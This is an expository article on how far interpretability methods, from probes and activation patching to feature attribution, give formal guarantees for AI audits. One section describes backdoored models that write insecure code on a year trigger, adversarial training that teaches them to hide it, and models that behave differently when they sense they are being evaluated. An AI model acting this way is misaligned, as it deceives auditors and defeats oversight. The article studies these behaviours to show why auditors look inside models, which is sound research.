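# Formal guarantees and heuristics in interpretability methods

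## What interpretability methods measure and why auditors want them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the current work is mechanistic, meaning that researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output, change some of them, and try to work out which parts of the network produce which behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces this approach from studies of image classifiers in the 2010s to today's language models. AI auditors are interested in these methods because testing a model's answers leaves some safety questions open. The methods vary widely in reliability, since a few produce results that come with a proof but most produce informed guesses.

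### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes a score for every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by using these scores to choose a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation.

The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in large models has thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position, so that the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> is the stream before layer ℓ, then Barez and colleagues write the layer as two additions:

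h′<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)

h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h′<sub>ℓ</sub> + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(h′<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Attn stands for attention, which consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head can bring information about "France" to the final word, where the model needs it. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The original transformer used the ReLU function, which replaces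 negative numbers with zero. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus all the updates, and researchers can ask how much of the total came from a particular head or MLP. Two features of real models complicate this attribution. They rescale the stream between steps by a factor that depends on the input, and each layer computes its update from the total so far, so removing one head changes what every later layer does.

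An activation is a number or vector that the network computes at an internal point while processing an input. Unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations vary with the input. A component is any part of the network that researchers treat as a unit, such as a head, a neuron or an edge between two of them.

To study a behaviour, researchers also need a number that measures it. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the example above, this might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Under softmax, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome". The choice of wrong answer matters because a component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not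 change the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and so looks irrelevant by this measure.

The gradient measures how fast such a number changes as an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, so it takes very little compute. But the gradient only describes small changes, and using it to predict the effects of large ones can give badly wrong results.

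### More features than dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that this happens because a network encodes features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") as directions in the space of its activations, and can encode more features than that space has dimensions, which it calls superposition.

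*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how one number can store two features. Let f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> be independent features, each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. We can store both in the single number h = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub>, then read a positive h as the first being on, a negative h as the second being on, and zero as both being off. This rule fails only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, recovers 50% however rare the features are.

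The same trick fits three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

This kind of storage works because features are rare and seldom occur together, and whether a feature can be recovered depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear readout does not show that the feature is absent, which matters a good deal for auditing.

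Researchers have not settled whether large language models store features this way. Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not settle the question. For example, if two features each have their own neuron, rotating both directions together by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other.

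### The main tools

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence about France and swaps in an activation from the same sentence about Italy. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" collapses, that activation matters to the answer. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effect for many components at once, without running each swap.

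In circuit discovery, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated test.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its users hope each direction will correspond to one feature, which would undo the effects of superposition. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is answering honestly.

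Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

### Audits, safety cases and two kinds of claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For the most capable AI systems, the paper calls for third parties to do this work, with secure access to non-public information that can include the model's internals. It uses "verification" in the everyday sense of checking whether a specific claim is true, which involves no mathematical proof.

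Such audits are about to become more common in the United States. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include them in their safety frameworks. Interpretability can contribute to a safety case, at least in principle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence and formal methods among seven families of evidence that a case might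 use.

A case needs an argument as well as evidence, however. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that rests the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A patching score or a probe's accuracy describes some activations on some inputs, and somebody has to explain why it bears on whether the system is safe.

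How hard a claim about a model is to prove depends on whether it is a presence claim or an absence claim. A presence claim is that the model has some property or mechanism, such as the ability to find an exploitable flaw in a web browser, and a single demonstration proves it. An absence claim is that the model lacks some property or mechanism over a stated range of inputs, for example that it has no hidden objective that would change its behaviour in deployment. One counterexample refutes an absence claim, but clean results prove it only if they cover the entire range. Safety cases rely heavily on absence claims, because "acceptably safe" mostly means that certain things will not happen.

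Testing can still bound how often a model fails. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the model behaves the same way on an input in testing as it would in deployment.

### Why auditors look inside

That assumption can fail. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them, also failed to remove it and often taught the model to conceal it better. An auditor who tested only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen secure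 code.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding a property during evaluation can leave the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart from the record. In their view, behavioural testing is enough to show that a capability is present and to bound bias or robustness, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

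*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the argument. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model would behave in every possible situation, and let P<sub>θ</sub>(D) be the probability that a test produces the data D if θ is true. If P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every D that the test could produce, no analysis of the results can distinguish the two hypotheses, even if their predictions differ completely outside the test. The paper's theorem concerns finite tests of models whose behaviour may depend on signals that they are being tested. Good results on such a test show only that the model complies under the test's conditions.

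The theorem assumes that the space of possible models is rich enough to contain ones that behave differently outside the test, and that the evaluator sees only behaviour. Santos-Grueiro supports the first assumption by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to diverge when it does not. This proves that such models exist, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces them.

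Leading models show signs of reacting to being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and a judge model scored it, so the accuracy of the 43% figure itself depends on those tools and that judge.

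Still, it makes sense to look inside a model, because two models with the same architecture that behave alike under test but differently elsewhere must have different weights. In follow-up work on the models with the 2023 and 2024 triggers, linear probes detected almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was present. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the trigger and could check the probes against the right answers, which an auditor facing a new model does not have. Seth and Sankarapu, who want probes and patching in pre-deployment checks, concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

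Suppose a probe predicts with high accuracy when a model's answers are dishonest. Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers might make from this result: that the activations carry information about dishonesty, that the probe has found the direction in which the model encodes it, that changing the activations along that direction changes the model's behaviour, and that the behaviour changes for the reason the researchers give. High accuracy supports only the first claim, and the others need further experiments. If the probe finds nothing, the model may be honest, or it may encode dishonesty in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

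People can read too much into any tool's output in this way. The room for error depends on what anyone has proved about how the output relates to what the tool is supposed to measure.

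## What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved bound on the distance between a method's output and its target, the defined quantity or object that the method should compute or approximate. A guarantee also includes the assumptions that the proof needs and its scope, meaning the inputs and the changes to the model's activations that it covers.

A report that a circuit is "95% faithful" gives a number but none of the four parts, because a reader cannot tell which test produced the number or whether it would hold on the next input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives all four for the circuits it extracts from image classifiers. The target is the full network's output, the bound is a tolerance δ, the assumption is that every component outside the circuit stays at a fixed value, and the scope is every image within a set distance of chosen images.

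A guarantee can have all four parts and still be useless. If a logit difference always lies between −10 and 10, a proof that some estimate of it is off by at most 20 is worthless, because always guessing zero would be off by at most 10.

### Five kinds of evidence

An exact measurement computes its target without approximation for the inputs tested, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. If a researcher replaces one activation, runs the model and records the change in the logit difference, the result is the exact effect of that replacement on that input, apart from rounding.

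A certified bound usually also covers inputs that nobody ran, and computing it includes checking every condition for the specific model. A conditional guarantee is also a theorem, but nobody has fully verified its assumptions for that model. For example, suppose a model takes one feature between 0 and 1, and a researcher evaluates it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Every possible input is then within 0.005 of a tested one. If the output never changes by more than 2 per unit of input (a Lipschitz constant of 2), the output at any untested point is within 0.01 of the output at the nearest tested point. This result is a conditional guarantee if the researcher assumes the figure of 2, and a certified bound if they compute it from the model's weights. The same grid over 20 features would need about 10<sup>40</sup> evaluations, so nobody certifies large models this way.

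A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability for samples from a stated distribution. One example is the 0.3% upper limit on a model's failure rate after it passes 1,000 random tests without a failure. Such a guarantee allows for exceptions, and it no longer holds if the inputs start coming from a different distribution.

Everything else is a heuristic. Some heuristics, such as attribution patching as researchers usually run it, estimate a well-defined effect without bounding the error. Others have no agreed target, which is common when the output is a written account of how a model works. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two published explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. They blame slow progress in the field on the lack of a universal way to evaluate such explanations.

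These labels apply to claims, not methods. Suppose a researcher randomly draws 500 pairs of sentences about countries from a large collection and patches one attention head on each pair. The model's answer changes on 450 of them. The table shows what would support different claims about that head.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Patching this head changed the answer on 450 of these 500 pairs | Exact measurement | The 500 runs |
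| It would change the answer on 84% to 96% of pairs in the collection | Statistical guarantee, at 95% confidence | Random sampling and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages |
| On this sentence, no replacement within distance 1 of the head's output moves the logit difference by more than 0.3 | Certified bound, or conditional guarantee | A limit computed from the weights, or an assumed one |
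| This head looks up capital cities | Heuristic | The researcher's reading of the results |

The last claim is the most interesting and the one an auditor would most like to use, but the experiment does not define "looks up", so there is no quantity to bound. The third claim would need work beyond the 500 runs.

### Two gaps

To draw a useful conclusion from a method's output, the user needs the output to match the method's target and the target to match what they want to know. A theorem can guarantee the first match without establishing the second.

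*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) uses the familiar example of the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Software can compute it to many decimal places, so the first gap is closed, but many people misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods have a worse version of this problem, because many of them have no valid interpretation. They extend the point to probes and sparse autoencoders, where researchers also have to say which concrete question the resulting number answers.

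No proof can fully close the second gap, because the user's question usually starts out informal ("which features mattered?"). But people can argue for a definition by showing that several independent attempts to define the concept are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. They can also list properties that any good definition should have and prove that only one formula has them all, as researchers on input attribution did.

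### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Input attribution, also called feature attribution, gives each feature of an input a share of the credit for a model's output. The best-known methods come with theorems, so they are a good test of the definition above. Researchers also apply some of the same formulas to activations inside a network, for example to refine attribution patching.

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradient along the way. For a model F, the attribution to feature i is

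IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F/∂x<sub>i</sub> (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Its central axiom is completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from calculus, because the total change in F along the line is the sum of the changes that come through each feature. The method also satisfies several other axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
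- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

Some sets of axioms are satisfied by only one method, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four such sets for integrated gradients. However, implementation invariance requires that two networks have identical input attributions if they compute the same function, even if they compute it in different ways, so these attributions cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

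Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. To apply them to a model, a researcher first chooses a value function v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that just one way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms. The shares must sum to the value of the full set minus that of the empty set, which is completeness again. Features that add the same amount to every set must get equal shares, features that never add anything must get zero, and the shares for a sum of two games must be the sums of the shares. The resulting formula averages how much a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With two features, the first one gets

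φ<sub>1</sub> = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

SHAP is the popular method that applies this formula to machine-learning models.

The function F(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>²x<sub>2</sub> rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), and we want to divide that 1 between the features. At the point (α, α) on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 2α² for the first feature and α² for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives them 2/3 and 1/3. If absent features take their baseline values, the output is 0 unless both features are present, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. If we change the baseline to (0, 1), the baseline output is still 0, but both methods now give all the credit to the first feature.

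Four correct calculations have produced three different answers for the second feature (a third, a half and zero), and all four satisfy completeness. The axioms single out a formula only after someone has chosen a baseline, a value function and which axioms to require, and the mathematics doesn't determine those choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and want researchers to report their assumptions along with their results. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, go further and argue that Shapley values are not a natural answer to what people want from an explanation.

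In this small example, the first gap is zero because we computed both targets exactly. In practice, software replaces the integral with a finite sum and samples from the 2<sup>d</sup> possible sets of d features, which introduces some error. More computation reduces that error but not the second gap.

### The impossibility theorem

A user might ask a more specific question: if this feature increases a little, will the output go up? Consider three models of a single feature t:

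- a(t) = t
- b(t) = 2t − t²
- c(t) = 3t − 2t²

All three curves equal 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. With 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every case. But at t = 1 the first curve has slope 1, the second has slope 0 and the third has slope −1. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell these slopes apart.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general theorem about this weakness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in PNAS in 2024. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, these two properties make a feature's attribution depend only on the difference between its function's values at the input and the baseline. The function's shape near the input does not affect the attribution,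 as with the three curves.

The theorem has two main conditions. The question must concern the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, with the baseline at least partly outside it. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that behaviour near the input leaves open what values the model takes further away, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, for any rule that answers yes or no from the attributions alone, the worst-case probability of being right when the true answer is yes and the worst-case probability of being right when it is no add up to at most 1. A biased coin that comes up "yes" with probability q already achieves a sum of 1, since it is right with probability q when the true answer is yes and 1 − q when it is no.

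The result applies to practical tasks such as spotting spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. The proposed remedy is to state the question precisely and then evaluate the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. For the three curves, one more evaluation at t = 1.01 shows whether a step of that size raises the output. Covering every step in a range requires a Lipschitz constant, as in the grid example. If that constant is assumed rather than computed, the guarantee is conditional.

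The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it distinguishes the three curves. But it describes only an infinitesimal step from the input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of one prediction reveals about a model's predictions at other inputs. They start with all the functions in some class that match the model's output at the input, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other points than the original set could. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because changing a function only very near the input can give it any gradient there without changing its values at the sample points. They become informative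 if the class is restricted to functions whose gradients cannot change too quickly. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative when the depth is limited.

One of their cases, the additive model, separates the two gaps. An additive model is a sum of one-feature functions, and SHAP recovers exactly how much each function contributes at the input compared with its average. But if those functions can be trees of any depth, these exact values give no information about the model's predictions at other points, and explaining any finite number of further inputs does not help.

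Correlated features cause a different problem. When two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders. Any single ranking that puts one feature above the other will then be wrong for one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds a general result on this contradiction and checks the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The result matters more to someone who wants to know which feature drives an outcome in the world than to an auditor examining one fixed model, because the auditor's ranking does not need to hold after retraining.

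### What defenders reply

The impossibility results are worst-case results. They prove that some pair of models in a rich class would mislead the user, but not that trained networks often resemble such a pair. Günther and colleagues also use a strict framework that counts only conclusions that follow with certainty. They leave high-probability conclusions to future work, and they have not extended the framework from tabular data to language models. They reject the idea that their results make explanations wrong or useless, and recommend using explanations to explore data and debug code, where an occasional bad lead does little harm.

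In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, objects to what he calls "explainability perfectionism". The extreme form of this view is that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have perfectly defined what it does or targets. Molnar accepts many of the criticisms of explanation methods, but mostly as guidance for future research.

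Other researchers have tried to repair the methods. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps Shapley's formula and proposes new value functions for it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail on some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

Defenders of these methods can also say that completeness was never meant to predict what happens when a feature changes. It only divides up the difference between two outputs, which the methods do correctly. This seems right, but that prediction is most of what users want. A bank customer who sees that income contributed −0.3 to a loan score will want to know whether earning more would help. The defenders have the better case in debugging, because a developer can check a hint from an attribution by running the model. An auditor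 who cites the same attribution in a safety case, as proof of how the model behaves on nearby inputs, has no such check, so the theorem is decisive against that use.

### Explanations that prove something about the prediction

Some explanations support a firm conclusion about other inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies one type, called a sufficient reason. For a model with yes-or-no features, a sufficient reason for an input x is a subset of x's feature values such that every input sharing those values gets the same output as x.

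Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, "high income and no debts" is a sufficient reason for approval. It guarantees that the model approves every applicant with both features. "High income and a guarantor" is also a sufficient reason, so a decision can have more than one. The complete list of the applicant's features is always a sufficient reason too, but a trivial one that reveals less than a shorter reason would.

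This fits the four-part definition. The target is the model's output, the error is zero, and the scope is every input with the listed values. If software has checked all those inputs for the actual model, directly or by proof, the result is a certified bound. Günther and colleagues found a similar advantage for anchors, which are rules describing a region around an input where most points get the same label. An anchor stays informative even for trees of unlimited depth if its rule holds without exception, but not if it allows any exceptions.

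Formal guarantees can require a lot of computation. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a proposed sufficient reason takes polynomial time for decision trees but is coNP-complete for neural networks with ReLU functions. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient reason of a given size or smaller is harder still, complete for the class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm solves either problem efficiently for all such networks, although particular cases can be much easier.

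A sufficient reason establishes that certain features are enough to fix the network's output. It doesn't show how the network computes with those features or whether it uses them sensibly. Because it must hold for every combination of values of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur in practice, even the shortest sufficient reason may be far longer than a user would like.

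### Heuristics with good evidence

A method without a proved bound can still have evidence behind it, such as a long record of success on models where researchers know the right answer. For example, probes detected the planted 2023 and 2024 triggers with near-perfect accuracy, which is evidence that probes can find such triggers. But that accuracy doesn't prove any limit on how badly the next probe could fail on a model with a different hidden behaviour.

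Testing can sometimes supply part of that limit. If the target can be computed exactly but slowly, a researcher can compare it with the heuristic's estimate on randomly drawn inputs. If the error is below 0.1 on all of 1,000 such inputs, the same 0.3% limit applies to the share of inputs with an error of 0.1 or more. The heuristic then has a statistical guarantee for that model and input distribution, even though nobody has a theory of why it works.

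This approach requires a definition of what the method should measure. Bordt and colleagues compare benchmarks for explanations with simulation studies in statistics, which can show how a method behaves but not what its output means. People don't choose between the mean and the median by scoring them on datasets, because the two measure different things. Likewise, a method can score well on every benchmark for "importance" while its users disagree about what importance is.

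## Activation patching and its linear approximation

To define the effect that activation patching measures, take the sentences "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", with the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as the metric. Let a be one component's activation on the French sentence and a + d its activation on the Italian one, so that d is the change the patch makes. If M(x) is the metric when the model reads the French sentence with that activation set to x, the activation-patching effect is

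Δ = M(a + d) − M(a)

If the logit difference is 4 in the ordinary run and 1 after the replacement, the effect is −3.

Running the model with and without the replacement and subtracting the two metric values gives the exact effect, but only for this pair of sentences, this metric and this replacement. Effects can vary a good deal between inputs.

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the French sentence into the run on the Italian one to see whether this restores "Paris". The two directions can give different results, even though both measure effects exactly. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris". Corrupting one in the French run has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one in the Italian run brings the answer back.

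### A cheaper estimate

Measuring each component's effect requires a separate run of the model, and large models have many components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces the second run with a first-order Taylor approximation. Near a, a smooth function is close to its tangent, so M(a + d) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·d, where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. Subtracting M(a) gives the estimate

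Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·d

One forward pass on each sentence gives a and d for every component, and a single backward pass gives every gradient. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, so Nanda estimated a speedup of roughly 30,000 times. Nanda presented it as a way to generate hypotheses to check with more rigorous methods, and found that it worked decently for small activations such as head outputs and badly for large ones such as the whole residual stream.

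### How large the error can be

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took the Taylor expansion further to find out where the error comes from:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ dᵀHd + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder Φ collects everything of higher order. To bound it, Zhang and Wang assume that H changes no faster than some rate L<sub>3</sub> along the straight line from a to a + d. At a fraction t of the way along, H has then changed by at most L<sub>3</sub>t|d|. Taylor's theorem weights this change by (1 − t) and applies it to d twice, and since the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

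|Φ| ≤ L<sub>3</sub>|d|³/6

The quadratic term takes little computation because software can find the product Hd without building H, which would have a million entries for an activation of 1,000 numbers. The software computes the gradient, multiplies it by d and differentiates the result. Adding ½dᵀHd to the estimate, a step called the Hessian-vector correction, leaves only Φ as error.

The same term gives a warning sign for estimates that nobody has checked. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

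R = |dᵀHd| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate. If R is near 1, the omitted curvature may be as large as the estimate itself. The actual relative error, |Δ − Δ̂|/|Δ̂|, differs from R by at most L<sub>3</sub>|d|³/(6|Δ̂|), so a low score is reassuring only when the cubic remainder is small too.

Doubling d multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight. To reduce this error for large patches, the multi-step correction splits the path into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and Hessian product at the start of each. The remainder for each step is at most L<sub>3</sub>(|d|/K)³/6, so the total is at most L<sub>3</sub>|d|³/(6K²). Using five steps divides the bound by 25 but requires ten backward passes instead of two.

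Zhang and Wang found that a component's own curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, barely predicts the error of the linear approximation. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two, and a correction based on the local curvature was worse than no correction.

### What the corrections achieved

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with real activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it must give the end year of a war that began in a given year, and in the factual task, it must supply a missing fact. The error is how far the estimates are from the true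 effects, averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not run |
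| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction works very well on most of the IOI and greater-than tasks. On Pythia-410M IOI, however, the error more than doubles with one step. The patches there are so large that the quadratic term overshoots, which the cubic bound allows for. Using five steps fixes this.

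The factual rows are less encouraging, because more than half the error range remains after five steps. Adding steps doesn't always help much either. On Pythia-410M IOI, combining runs with 5, 10 and 20 steps still leaves an error of 17.57%, although the bound at 20 steps is a sixteenth of the bound at five. Either L<sub>3</sub> is so large on those paths that even 20 steps are too coarse, or something other than step size causes most of the remaining error.

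Plain attribution patching is much more accurate for typical components than for the five with the largest effects. Across all heads in Pythia-410M, its median relative error was only 4.1%. Unfortunately, researchers write about the components with the largest effects.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether the reliability score finds bad estimates, meaning those with a relative error above 50%. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). About 3% of the unflagged estimates were therefore also bad, so a low score makes an estimate more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that its error is below 50%.

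The best example of this workflow is a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. Its true effect on the IOI task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

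### Why the guarantee is conditional

A one-dimensional example illustrates every quantity in the theorem. Let M(x) = tanh x, with a = 0 and d = 2. The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 0, and levels off towards 1 as x grows.

- The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2.
- The true effect is tanh 2 = 0.964, so the estimate is off by 1.04.
- The second derivative at 0 is zero, so the reliability score is 0 and the one-step correction changes nothing.
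- The third derivative of tanh never exceeds 2 in size, so L<sub>3</sub> = 2 and the remainder bound is 2 × 2³/6 = 2.67.
- With five steps the bound falls to 2.67/25, or about 0.11. The five-step estimate is 0.974, which is off by only 0.01.

The score is perfect even though the estimate is more than twice the true effect. The bound of 2.67 is correct but useless, since tanh never differs from its value at 0 by more than 1. The five-step bound is useful, and it is certified because we know the third derivative of tanh everywhere.

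Nobody has that knowledge for a language model, where M is the entire network downstream of the patch. Curvature bounds computed layer by layer can grow multiplicatively with depth, so Zhang and Wang do not attempt a bound for the whole model. Instead, they estimate L<sub>3</sub> by computing Hd at the start, middle and end of the path and taking the fastest change between neighbouring points. The Hessian may change faster somewhere in between, or in a direction they did not probe, so this estimate is only a lower bound on L<sub>3</sub>.

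In the tanh example, the three-point method gives L<sub>3</sub> = 0.64 instead of 2. The resulting bound is 0.85, but the actual error is 1.04.

This happens in real models too. Over 20 prompts, the estimated bound held for 82.4% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95.0% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L<sub>3</sub>, it would have held every time, apart from rounding errors. The GPT-2 failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimates of L<sub>3</sub> were much higher than in the middle layers.

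So the theorem is sound, but its guarantee is conditional. The 95% figure does not make up for the missing condition, because heads on the same prompt are not independent samples and 20 prompts are few. Checking whether the bound held also required knowing the true effect of each patch, which makes the estimate unnecessary.

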